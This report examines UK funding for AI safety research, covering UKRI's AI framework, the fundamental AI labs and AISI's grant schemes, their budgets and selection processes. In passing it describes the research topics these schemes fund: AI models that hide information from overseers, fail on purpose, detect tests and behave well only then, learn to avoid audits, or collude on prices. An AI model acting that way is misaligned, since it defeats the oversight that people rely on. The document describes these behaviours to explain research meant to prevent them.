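In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute, that it should put defence, national security and sovereign capabilities at the centre of its work. He warned that the government could review the institute's longer-term funding. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced her departure that September. Kyle's letter followed the AI Opportunities Action Plan, in which Matt Clifford asked how the institute could do more for the government's aims.

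The Haldane principle prevented Kyle from choosing between two EPSRC proposals, but he could put pressure on an institute that depends on a single large grant. A shift towards defence probably helps researchers who work on attacks against AI systems, since the armed forces need systems that enemies cannot fool. It offers less to those who work on fairness or public services, who had been part of the institute's community since before the current debate about AI safety.

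### The AI framework of February 2026

UKRI published its first AI strategy on 19 February 2026, with £1.6 billion for the four years to 2030. AI is its largest investment area for the period. Some of the £1.6 billion is for work UKRI will do on behalf of DSIT, its parent ministry at the time, and was "subject to change", according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. UKRI expects to spend additional money on AI through its general programmes.

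The framework has six priorities: technology development, AI in research, skills, adoption by business and public services, responsible and trustworthy AI, and data and infrastructure. When it launched the strategy, UKRI gave figures for three investments: up to £250 million for cloud computing, up to £137 million for AI in science, and £36 million to upgrade a supercomputer at Cambridge. The government had already announced all three. They total up to £423 million, and none of them is for safety.

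UKRI has three goals for responsible and trustworthy AI by 2031. It wants regulated industries to be using AI systems that are demonstrably safe, fair and accountable. It also wants regulation to be based on better evidence from UKRI-funded studies, and Britain to share the lead on global standards for "safer, greener AI".

UKRI has committed to bringing researchers, regulators and users of AI into single funding programmes, supporting technical research on "assurance, safety, explainability, bias mitigation", and collaborating with other countries on standards. It will also help the AI projects it funds to develop the technology responsibly, through training and tools that it may make compulsory "where appropriate". This last commitment could reach further than the others because it applies to every AI project UKRI funds, but it provides training and tools rather than funding for safety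 research as such.

UKRI promised a delivery plan, which might attach a budget and a number of grants to these commitments. For now, the goals are the best evidence of what it intends to fund, and they concern assurance. Alignment appears once, in the foreword, where Charlotte Deane lists it with environmental impact, malicious use and regulation among the issues UKRI must take into account. Security comes under a different priority, adoption, where UKRI plans to work with national security agencies on AI for cyber defence and intelligence.

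### The fundamental AI labs

In March 2026 the government offered up to £40 million over six years for one university-led lab to build new kinds of AI, the first big investment under the framework. It hoped the lab would fix what DSIT's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* called "hallucinations, unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning". Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, chaired the panel that judged the applications, according to Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research*.

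UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* gives the terms of the call:

| Part of the award | Full economic cost | What EPSRC pays |
|---|---|---|
| First research grant, 18 months | Up to £7.5 million | Up to £6 million |
| Training grant for at least 10 PhD students, six years | Up to £1.9 million | Up to £1.9 million |
| Second research grant, five years, subject to review | Up to £40 million | Up to £32 million |

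EPSRC's three payments add up to £39.9 million. The lab would also get 2 million hours a year on the AI Research Resource's graphics processing units (GPUs). That is equivalent to about 230 GPUs running continuously, a small fraction of what the leading AI companies use to train a model.

On 23 June ministers announced two labs instead of one, with up to £60 million between them. That averages up to £30 million per lab, while the call had offered up to £40 million for one. *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, Ntumba's article for Imperial College London's news service, also puts one lab's share at £30 million. Each lab starts with about £8 million, according to UKRI, so a £30 million share would leave roughly £22 million for the second stage, down from up to £32 million in the call. EPSRC planned the assessment for autumn 2026 and aimed to confirm the results by the start of February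 2027. Until then, only about £16 million across the two labs is firm.

UCL leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. David Barber, who also runs EPSRC's generative AI hub, directs the lab, according to the Gen AI Hub's *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible*. SOFAIR plans to develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. Its researchers argue that today's systems fall short on robust reasoning, explainability and awareness of their own uncertainty, and they are building a foundation model to test new designs, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*. Yarin Gal, the government taskforce's research director in 2023, is one of the academic partners.

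Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, with UCL and Imperial. Jakob Foerster, an engineering professor, directs it. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) describes three lines of research: alternatives to backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks; AI that learns and makes discoveries with people; and robots that learn under real-world limits. BOLD plans to begin with 12 fellows and 18 PhD students. By September it had merged five existing research groups and was working with companies including the chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD, according to the university.

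Neither lab has a separate research strand on safety, and EPSRC did not ask for one. It set no priorities beyond new, fundamental AI development, and wanted applicants to consider bias, privacy, security and ethics "where appropriate". Foerster says BOLD's systems will be "better aligned with human needs", and Oxford says they will operate safely, but these are hopes for the systems rather than research questions.

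SOFAIR comes closer to safety research. A model that can detect its own uncertainty can request help instead of guessing, and one that people can explain is easier to check. Both properties would help a safety researcher, but they would not show whether the model had the right aims, since a system can be accurate, confident and clear while doing something nobody wanted.

The labs' commitment to openness could both help and harm safety. BOLD will release its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which will let academics study the insides of systems that companies usually keep closed. But anyone will also be able to retrain the models to remove their safeguards, and the lab cannot take back a release. This matters little for small experimental models, but more if either lab matches the best commercial ones. The labs' launch announcements do not discuss this risk.

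### Searching Gateway to Research

Gateway to Research is UKRI's free public database of the projects it funds. Anyone can use it to look for safety research in three steps:

1. Enter a phrase in quotation marks, such as "AI safety", so that the search does not pick up every project that mentions both AI and safety somewhere.
2. Narrow the results to projects, then filter by funder, start date and whether the project is still active.
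3. Open each record to read the abstract, dates, lead organisation and value of the award, or download the list as a spreadsheet.

A keyword search returns projects whose records contain the search terms, whatever the projects are about, so the number of results is a poor measure of the field.

Many AI safety projects don't use the term "AI safety". None of the programmes named in this section has that phrase in its title, even Safe and Trusted AI and SAINTS. UKRI's *Turing AI Fellowship* record describes work on the fundamental limits of AI that learns from data, meant to help its users "prevent incidents before they occur". That is safety research by most definitions, but the summary uses the words "trustworthy" and "responsible" instead. A group that wrote "trustworthy autonomous systems" in 2020 to match a UKRI programme has good reason to write "AI safety" or "AI security" now, so a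 rise in the number of projects using these terms may reflect new vocabulary as much as new research.

Searching for "alignment" has the opposite problem, because it returns too many irrelevant results. Biologists align DNA sequences, physicists align lasers, and almost anyone can promise alignment with government priorities. UKRI's own framework uses "align" or a related word five times, but only one of these refers to AI alignment. The others concern incentives, programmes, data services and infrastructure.

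The funding figures in the database cause further errors. The database lists the whole award under the university that leads it. King's College London received £5 million of the original £31 million for Responsible AI UK, but someone searching by lead organisation would credit all £31 million to Southampton. Responsible AI UK's keystone projects are funded from the same grant, so adding them to the Southampton award would count £10.5 million twice. Individual records for PhD students at the doctoral centres usually show no money, because their funding is recorded in the award to the centre.

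A more reliable method starts by searching for a wide set of terms, including "trustworthy", "assurance", "verification", "robustness" and "interpretability". Two people then read the abstracts separately, sort the projects using written definitions, and compare their answers. This takes days rather than minutes, but the differences between their answers show how much the total depends on judgement.

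A cruder estimate adds up the named programmes. Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, Responsible AI UK and the two doctoral centres come to about £84 million. That is nearly as much as the combined budgets of AISI's grant schemes and Safeguarded AI, although the council money covers a longer period and starts about five years earlier. A stricter count, limited to the technical nodes on autonomous systems, the Queen Mary and Glasgow projects, and the doctoral centres, gives about £35 million. The figure for alignment alone is close to zero. All three counts are probably too low because they leave out safety projects inside the hubs, at the Turing Institute and among individual grants.

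### Open-call grants

Individual grants are the hardest part of the councils' funding to measure, and the most likely place to find alignment research that was not solicited through a programme. Under what the councils call responsive mode, researchers choose their own topic and when to apply. After peer review, a panel ranks each proposal against others in the same broad discipline, and EPSRC funds them in ranked order until the money runs out.

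This suits safety researchers whose questions do not match a current programme. A theorist could propose a study of when an AI system has a reason to hide information from its operators, without presenting it as a security problem or a public service. But no money is reserved for safety, so the proposal would compete with others on databases, computer chips and programming languages. Its reviewers might also know little about the subject. EPSRC also helped to run AISI's competition on systemic safety, but that scheme had a separate budget and a set subject.

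In most years of the past decade, EPSRC has funded between a fifth and a third of the proposals it received. The rate depends on the size of the budget and the number of applicants, and UKRI does not publish a separate rate for AI safety. At a success rate of one in four, a researcher who submits three unrelated proposals has a 42% chance of winning nothing. An established professor with several projects can cope with that more easily than a new lecturer trying to hire a first postdoctoral researcher.

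EPSRC does not accept uninvited resubmissions, and in the call for the fundamental AI labs it applied this rule to projects previously submitted to UKRI "or any other funder". On that wording, an academic whom AISI had turned down would have to change the project substantially before submitting it to EPSRC.

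## What do AISI's small grants pay for?

AISI has run two grant schemes that pay at most £200,000 a project. The Systemic AI Safety Grants funded 20 one-year projects on how workplaces, public services and infrastructure can cope with AI. Universities led 17 of them. The Challenge Fund also covered research on the models themselves, but AISI does not appear to have published a list of its winners. The maximum grant under either scheme pays for roughly one researcher for a year, with some money left for a professor's time and other costs.

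### How AISI chose the systemic safety projects

The first £4 million of the £8.5 million budget was for about 20 projects, and the rest would follow "in due course", according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The opening round offered 12-month "seed grants", with larger awards to come, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge.

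AISI wanted research on risks that could arise within two to five years. Its staff already tested whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A systemic project would study how vulnerable a power grid or hospital is to such an attack and how to reduce the damage, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gave the example of dealing with fake images by changing the platforms that spread them rather than the models that generate them.

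The AI Safety Institute's guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, required the project lead to work for an eligible British organisation, but allowed overseas partners to receive up to 30% of the cost. Each researcher could lead only one application and join one other, but a university could submit any number. Applicants first gave a rough budget, and those shortlisted then gave a detailed one.

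EPSRC and Innovate UK then ran the review in two stages. More than 150 reviewers from outside UKRI and AISI assessed over 300 applications and shortlisted 82.

The organisers had warned that they might use partial randomisation to draw up the shortlist. This means letting the best proposals through, rejecting the weakest and drawing lots among the rest. Reviewers tend to agree on the best and worst proposals, but they often score the others so closely that the order means little. Drawing lots saves them from arguing over tiny differences and can help an unusual proposal that divides them. AISI credited the shortlist to the reviewers without mentioning a draw, so the organisers may never have used one.

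An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, assessed the 82 proposals on merit and potential impact. AISI then chose the winners, using the panel's recommendations and the programme's aims, and named them in *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. It did not publish the recommendations, so outsiders cannot tell how often it departed from them.

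Fewer than 7% of applicants won a grant. At most just over a quarter were shortlisted, and about a quarter of those succeeded. Shortlisted applicants had about the same chance of winning a grant as ordinary EPSRC applicants.

### The 20 projects

Thirteen universities led the 17 university projects, if the first organisation listed on each entry is counted as the leader. Oxford led three, and Edinburgh and King's College London led two each. Three more British universities, Anglia Ruskin, Sussex and University College London (UCL), were partners. The university-led projects could have received at most £3.4 million in total, part of which went to partners outside British universities.

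| Organisations | First-named lead | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Adel Bibi | Safety of AI agents that operate a computer |
| Oxford | Nick Hawes | How AI should handle hard choices |
| Oxford, McGill, Mila | Michael Bronstein | Trustworthy AI agents for judging whether information is true |
| Edinburgh | Alexander Serb | An AI guide to investment strategies |
| Edinburgh | Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone | AI agents in competitive and cooperative games |
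| King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics | Caitlin Bentley | Workforce skills for safe AI-enabled machines |
| King's College London | Yali Du | Cooperation among AI agents |
| Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin | Brian Sheil | Safety of AI in the public sector |
| Coventry | Qian Lu | Risks of synthetic data in developing self-driving vehicles |
| East Anglia, Sussex | Farhana Ferdousi Liza | Resilience and accountability in AI |
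| Glasgow, Edinburgh | Mark McGill | AI in smart wearable devices |
| Imperial College London | Marios Kogias | Running AI models confidentially |
| Leeds | Syed A. R. Zaidi | AI agents in telecoms |
| Nottingham | Carl Macrae | Investigating and learning from AI incidents |
| Queen Mary, University of London | Gina Neff | Countering AI risks in the workplace |
| Southampton, UCL, Queensland University of Technology | Shoaib Ehsan | Finding where people are from images |
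| Ulster | John Keers | AI agents in judicial decisions |
| Alan Turing Institute | Alexander Babuta | Disinformation during security incidents |
| Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square | Martin Thomson | AI in high-hazard workplaces |
| Newton's Tree | Haris Shuaib | Oversight of language models in medicine |

Southampton's project, PRIV-LOC, is about AI models that can work out where a photograph was taken. They can do this even without location data, from details such as road markings, plants and shopfronts. Someone who posts a picture from a window may reveal their address without knowing it. Ehsan's team set out to measure the risk and look for remedies in technology and in how people use it. His partners include Jack Stilgoe, who studies the social side of science and technology at UCL.

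The Oxford project on hard choices brings together a roboticist, Nick Hawes, and a philosopher, Ruth Chang. Many AI systems score each option and choose the highest, so one option must always be better than, worse than or equal to another. Chang argues for a fourth possibility, which she calls parity. Suppose a patient is torn between a treatment that offers a longer life and one that offers a more comfortable life. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one would settle the matter, but often it does not. A system that recognised parity could pass such a decision to a person instead of choosing by score. AISI described the work as improving AI decision theory so that systems make "safer and more aligned choices", which brings it closer to alignment research than most of the other projects.

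Several groups studied what happens when AI agents deal with one another. AISI wanted to know how competition or collusion might arise in games "without designer intent". The question also matters outside games. For example, shops might let AI agents set their prices, and each agent might learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. Testing each agent alone might not reveal the problem.

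Macrae's project at Nottingham set out to develop processes for learning from failures involving AI. They would be similar to the established ones for aircraft crashes, in which investigators find the cause and pass the lessons on to other airlines. A hospital could then avoid repeating another hospital's mistake with an AI tool.

The AI Safety Institute planned to start the grants on 5 February 2025. It published the list of winners under the new name it adopted on 14 February, and by about June 2025 it described the projects as under way. They had 12 months, so they should have finished by summer 2026. AISI required winners to submit a report at the end of the grant, make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public, and release any software under an open-source licence. The surest way to look for results is to search for each group's papers by the names in the table.

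### The second phase

AISI appears never to have opened the larger second phase. The first phase left £4.5 million of the announced budget, but DSIT's January 2026 progress report did not mention a new round. Nor did any post title on the *AISI Blog* from late April 2025 to April 2026. AISI announced the Alignment Project and changes to the Challenge Fund on the blog in that period, so it would probably have announced a new systemic round there too.

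AISI designed the first phase to prepare for the second. It told applicants that one of its main measures of success would be finding promising directions for larger grants. The most promising projects could receive further funding and grow into longer ones, according to the UK government's original announcement. Without a second phase, a successful team had to find another funder, and few other schemes funded the same kind of work.

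The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, close to the £4.5 million left over, but there is no evidence that AISI moved the leftover money into it. The fund only partly replaced the systemic safety grants. One of its subjects, societal resilience, overlaps with systemic safety, and the £200,000 ceiling was the same. But the fund did not accept businesses, so Newton's Tree, the health technology company in the table, could not have led a bid.

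AISI's own staff have continued to study the subject. Its societal resilience team has published blog posts on AI-enabled crime, fraud and what people use AI agents for. However, the plan to pay larger sums to researchers outside the institute lapsed.

### What the Challenge Fund offered

The Challenge Fund awarded between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, and universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply. Its four priority areas were safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Control means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if its aims were wrong. For example, a second, more trusted model might check every action before it takes effect.

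AISI also accepted proposals on other subjects within its remit. It published its own research agenda in May 2025 and in June revised the fund's priorities to match, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. Applicants had to show that the research would not happen without the grant. This could be difficult for a well-funded group, which would have to explain why it was not already doing the work.

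Research groups first sent AISI a short expression of interest and a statement that they were eligible. If AISI liked the idea, one of its research sponsors helped the group write the full proposal. The published process does not mention outside reviewers, whereas outside reviewers had drawn up the shortlist for the systemic grants. Applicants therefore had less assurance that someone independent of AISI would judge the science.

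AISI changed the timetable and the payment terms within three months, after complaints from potential applicants. The original terms come from the *AISI Challenge Fund* listing on the government's grants website, and the later ones from AISI.

| Step | Terms at launch, March 2025 | Terms by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the expression of interest | Within 12 weeks | Within 2 to 4 weeks |
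| Writing the full proposal | Agreed case by case | Usually 2 weeks |
| Funding decision | Within 12 weeks | Within 4 weeks |
| Start after signing the agreement | Within 4 weeks | Kick-off meeting within 2 weeks |
| Payment | At the end, once AISI approved a final report | Monthly in arrears, against milestones |

The launch terms gave AISI up to 24 weeks to decide, not counting the time to write the proposal. This was hard to reconcile with DSIT's promise, in the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. The later timetable totalled about ten weeks.

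The change in payment mattered most to small organisations. On the launch terms, the host of a £200,000 project might have had to cover a full year of costs, then wait for AISI to approve its final report before being paid. A large university can cover that, but a charity with five staff may not be able to. With monthly payments over 12 months, the host would be waiting for about £17,000 at a time, plus any further costs that built up while AISI processed the claim.

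The fund received more than 100 applications in its first three months. It closed to new applications on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts. Two days earlier, AISI had announced a larger scheme for alignment research, the Alignment Project, with awards of up to £1 million.

### Who won the Challenge Fund?

AISI does not appear to have published a list of winners or the number of awards. Its grants page described the fund but named no projects. The blog's post titles up to April 2026 include the 60 Alignment Project awards but no announcement of small-grant winners. The Contracts Finder notice, last edited in October 2025, has no award details. It gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and end of the contract, which looks like a placeholder.

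The £5 million would have paid for 25 grants of the maximum size or 100 of the minimum. If AISI awarded all of it, applicants probably had better odds than they did for the systemic grants. Even with only 25 awards, the odds would have been as low only if there were about 375 applicants. But there is no public evidence that AISI awarded the full sum, and the systemic scheme's budget shrank after it was announced.

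Without a list, readers also cannot tell what share went to British universities, or how AISI divided the money between the four priority areas. AISI may be withholding details partly because it does not want to advertise, for example, a project on defeating a particular company's safeguards. That is a weaker reason for withholding the number of awards and their total value.

Individual winners may still be named in university news, the acknowledgements of research papers or the government's published grant data. A list compiled from these sources would be useful but uneven, because universities publicise some grants much more than others.

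### What £200,000 buys

If a postdoctoral researcher costs a university £60,000 a year in salary, pension and national insurance, and the university spends the same again on buildings and central services, the full cost is £120,000 a year. These are round figures for illustration, and real costs vary by university and seniority. At that rate, a £200,000 grant would cover the researcher for 12 months and leave £80,000 for part of a professor's time, computing, travel and perhaps a second researcher for a few months. A £50,000 award from the Challenge Fund would cover the researcher for about five months. The scheme's rules on overheads determine how much of the full cost the university recovers.

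Partnerships leave each university with little money. If the three universities behind PRIV-LOC split £200,000 equally, each would get about £67,000, enough to fund one researcher for less than seven months. The 30% limit on money going abroad would cap the Australian partner's share at £60,000.

Besides money, AISI offered systemic grant holders computing resources where they needed them and regular contact with its staff. It said it might provide computing power to Challenge Fund projects too. This could be valuable to a group that tests large models, since running the experiments can cost as much as employing the person who designs them.

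The fixed end date of a systemic grant was a bigger constraint than its size. Universities often take several months to advertise a post, interview and wait for the new researcher to leave another job. The terms ruled out extensions except in exceptional circumstances under equality law, and the university had to cover any overspend. A new lecturer who had to recruit might lose a third of the year, while a group with a suitable researcher already on staff could begin at once. This gave large, established groups an advantage unrelated to the quality of their ideas. A 12-month grant is also too short to fund a whole PhD.

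There is still a good argument for making many small awards in a young field. The AI Safety Institute said it wanted to fund groups "we have little awareness of or so far underestimated". The winners included Coventry, East Anglia and Ulster as well as Oxford and Cambridge, and their projects ranged from court decisions to telecoms. If most of the projects led nowhere, AISI would have spent little to find that out. All 17 university-led projects together could cost at most £3.4 million, slightly less than UKRI gave to a single keystone project under Responsible AI UK.

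That argument depends on someone paying to continue the projects that work. A researcher on a 12-month contract usually starts looking for the next job well before it ends. Without a second phase, the people who had learned most from a successful project were likely to leave before anyone could build on it.

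## What does the Alignment Project pay for?

The Alignment Project pays for alignment research, which was only one of the Challenge Fund's four priorities and is not the main subject of any large research council programme. AISI launched the project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). Awards range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the maximum is five times that of AISI's small grants. AISI encouraged researchers it had turned down for those grants to apply to the project (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025).

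### Who pays for it

AISI leads a coalition of public bodies, companies, charities and investors.

| Type of funder | Partners at launch, July 2025 | Partners who joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public or publicly supported bodies | UKRI, ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| AI and cloud computing companies | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) | OpenAI, Microsoft |
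| Charitable and venture funders | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures |

Some partners do not pay through AISI. DSIT, AISI's parent ministry at the time, paid for a project in Germany, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen. CIFAR's research programme paid for two projects at the Canadian institute Amii, as Amii (2026) reported. The Alignment Project's total therefore combines several funders' money, and British taxpayers provided only part of it. The February announcements give a figure only for OpenAI's contribution, so the contributions from UKRI and ARIA are unknown.

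Official accounts also differ on whether the £27 million total is funding available or funding awarded. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* described it as the funding "available" for alignment research. By mid-August, AISI was reporting on the project's website that it had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round.

Both statements are true if AISI and its partners awarded the whole £27 million fund in the first round, as the other evidence suggests. OpenAI said its money would pay for more projects in the current round, and AISI then dropped its plan for a second round. Sixty awards from £27 million would average £450,000, well within the permitted range.

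The cash awards may total less, because the launch offer included £5 million in AWS cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). AISI did not say whether the credits counted towards the £15 million. If they did, the cash awards total about £22 million, or about £370,000 each.

### A research agenda for people outside AI

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets the goals of stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and designing systems that do not attempt such actions. It divides the work into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

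Complexity theory is the study of how much computation a problem requires. AISI wants to apply it to cases where people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones, according to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*. The supervisor cannot redo all the work, but may still catch a lie. Suppose two AI systems report different results from a calculation with a million steps. A judge can ask each for its result at the halfway point. If they agree there, the dispute lies in the second half, and if they differ, it lies in the first. About 20 such questions narrow the dispute to one step, which the judge can check directly. If one system is honest, the judge will find out which. Few real tasks can be divided so neatly, and AISI asked for proofs of both what such methods can do and what they cannot.

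The agenda also includes cryptography, which CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement* (2025), the Canadian call for proposals, groups with information theory. Cryptographers study how to hide a message and how to check a claim made by someone they do not trust. Both problems arise if an AI system might conceal information from its overseers.

Learning theory studies how a system applies its training to new situations. According to UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a model may do well in training and still behave unsafely when conditions change or an attacker finds the right prompt. Standard theory might show that a model fails in one case in 10,000, assuming failures occur at random. But an advanced model could choose when to fail, according to the agenda of UK AISI's alignment team. Even if it rarely failed, it could do so in the case that matters most.

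Economists study how people with different aims respond to incentives. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, UK AISI says it hopes economists can find rules under which AI agents that plan strategically still do what people want.

The Alignment Project funds cognitive scientists to study the human side of training. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, and UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, biases and moral blind spots among the reasons those judgements go wrong. Hiring more judges helps only with random mistakes. If 11 judges each make an independent mistake 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only about 1% of the time. But if they all prefer answers that sound confident, a bigger panel will still favour those answers.

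AISI recruited from these fields because it thought AI safety researchers underrated them, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, advertised the fund on a forum for users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He wanted more experts in theory and software verification to work on safety, including people new to the subject (Irving 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*).

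On the project's website, UK AISI quotes a further reason from two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, who both favour provable guarantees. Lincoln argues that such guarantees suit cases where a solution must withstand "optimization pressure". Training pushes a model towards whatever earns a high score, so the model can find gaps in a safeguard that works only most of the time.

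But a proof covers only a mathematical description of an AI system, and that description may leave out something important about the real system. AISI's alignment team accepts this and expects theory to be one part of the argument that a system is safe, alongside tests of its behaviour and studies of its internal workings.

This agenda opens the fund to mathematicians, economists and psychologists at British universities who would have had little reason to apply to a call on responsible AI. They still needed a strong research record, and AISI warned people changing careers that it was less likely to approve applications without evidence of successful work in the field.

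### How AISI chose 60 projects

Applicants first sent an expression of interest, which included up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. AISI's research sponsors, the staff who also advise applicants, judged each expression of interest on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team.

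AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and shortlisted 101. Under the timetable, shortlisted teams had about four weeks to work with a sponsor on a full proposal. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. Sponsors could not sit on the final panel, a rule AISI said would prevent them from favouring proposals they had helped to write. This process gave applicants more independent scrutiny than the Challenge Fund's published process did.

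At most 7.5% of applicants to the Alignment Project won a grant, much the same as for the systemic safety grants. But around 60% of shortlisted teams succeeded, compared with about a quarter in the earlier scheme, so AISI's staff made most of the decisions at the first stage. Under the timetable, they had one week, from 10 to 17 September 2025, to sort all the expressions of interest. AISI may have taken longer, but in a week it would be easy to misjudge a novel idea from an unfamiliar field.

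### What the projects study

The three projects that AISI described in its announcement are all in North America. They still show what the agenda looks like in practice.

The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying how to set the rules under which AI systems operate. Part of their project concerns "memory design". An employee who has seen which transactions the auditors check cannot forget it, and may use the knowledge later. An AI agent that processes payments could start each day with no memory of earlier checks, which would make it harder for the agent to learn how to avoid them. But the agent would also lose useful experience, and the researchers will examine such trade-offs.

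Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training to reduce its errors. Many versions of a model can score equally well, and developers cannot easily predict which one an optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, which should behave according to a known probability distribution. If a simple version of a model is misaligned and a more complex one is aligned, researchers might be able to estimate the chance of reaching each and change the odds. The team has not yet shown that this works for large models, and will also test whether better prediction gives any practical control.

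The third project is by LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the Alignment Project. LawZero is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

Other winners have announced their awards. The German team is studying whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. This matters to AISI because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass them all and still be dangerous. Ben Van Roy at Stanford is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. His colleague John Duchi leads a project on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

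### How much went to British universities?

When they announced the winners, neither AISI nor ministers said how many projects were in Britain. AISI's announcement links to a list of awardees that would allow an exact count. The awards described above give an upper limit. At least four projects are in the United States, three in Canada and one in Germany. If Britain is one of the eight countries, the other four must have at least one project each. That makes at least 12 projects abroad and at most 48, or 80%, in Britain, including any at British companies and charities. The real share is probably well below this, since the 12 include only publicised awards and one project for each remaining country.

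Even a modest share of the awards would matter to British universities. Eight average awards would total £3.6 million, slightly more than the maximum of £3.4 million for all 17 university-led systemic safety projects combined.

### Project length, computing and advice

AISI's guidance on project length was confusing. In *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, it told applicants to keep costs in proportion to a project of four to six months. In its answers to questions, it explained that this was the recommended length for projects it funded directly, and that six to 24 months was normal across the coalition. Neither was a strict limit. The shorter length may reflect the government's budget year, since a four-month project starting in late November 2025 would have ended in March 2026, just before the new financial year.

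An average award of £450,000 would have been hard to spend in six months. If a postdoctoral researcher costs about £120,000 a year, it would pay for seven or eight people over that period, more than most groups could recruit at short notice. Over two years it would pay for about two. AISI did not treat six months as a limit. For example, the German project, which DSIT funds directly, will last two years and support five full-time researchers, though one project is not enough to tell how long most of them run.

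The Alignment Project offers 100% of eligible costs and a choice of three ways to calculate overheads. Grants can pay for PhD students during the project, but not for a full four-year PhD. AISI allowed applicants to include recruitment time in their plans, which makes the scheme easier for a new lecturer to use than the systemic safety grants. If the lead researcher moves to another university, AISI ends the agreement, so the money does not automatically follow them.

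Successful applicants can ask for cloud computing and credits for using commercial AI models. The £5 million from AWS would give each project about £83,000 if shared equally among 60. Theorists may need little of it, which would leave more for groups running large experiments. An AISI researcher can also advise each project throughout, typically in monthly calls. This could help an economist or mathematician new to AI safety avoid working on a problem that real AI systems don't have. Companies may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in return for a share of the business.

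### The missing second round

AISI and ministers had promised the second round for summer 2026. By mid-August AISI had all but ruled it out for the year, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. AISI gave no reason, but the simplest explanation is that the first round had used up the money, and OpenAI's £5.6 million had gone towards extending that round.

The delay leaves the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out with no obvious place to apply for funding. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a future round. The extra £120 million that AFP reported in October could pay for new grants, but AISI also has to fund its own staff and testing.

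### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the project's £27 million. Four of the coalition's members, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS, sell AI systems or the computing that runs them. AISI also tests leading companies' models, so it takes research money from businesses whose products it examines. The worry is that these companies could steer academics away from research that would embarrass them, or make AISI reluctant to criticise a donor.

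OpenAI replies in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not create or influence the selection process, but paid for more projects that experts had already vetted. The timetable supports this, since applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced the money, and AISI had planned to finish its decisions in November. Renaissance Philanthropy is helping to administer the grant.

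That answer covers only OpenAI and the first round. Anthropic and AWS were also members of the coalition from the start, and AISI's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria. Funders other than AISI can also set their own grant terms, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publishing would depend on who funded the project, so a university should check which coalition member is funding an award before it signs.

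Zico Kolter, one of the project's advisers, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, well before the company backed the project. The advisers guide the project's research focus, but AISI does not list them among the people who make funding decisions.

The case for company money is that it pays for independent research in a field short of funds. OpenAI argues that independent researchers should pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working, and that companies have no particular advantage in much of this research. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI's contribution was more than 60% of that amount. Without it, the project would have funded about 12 fewer awards of average size.

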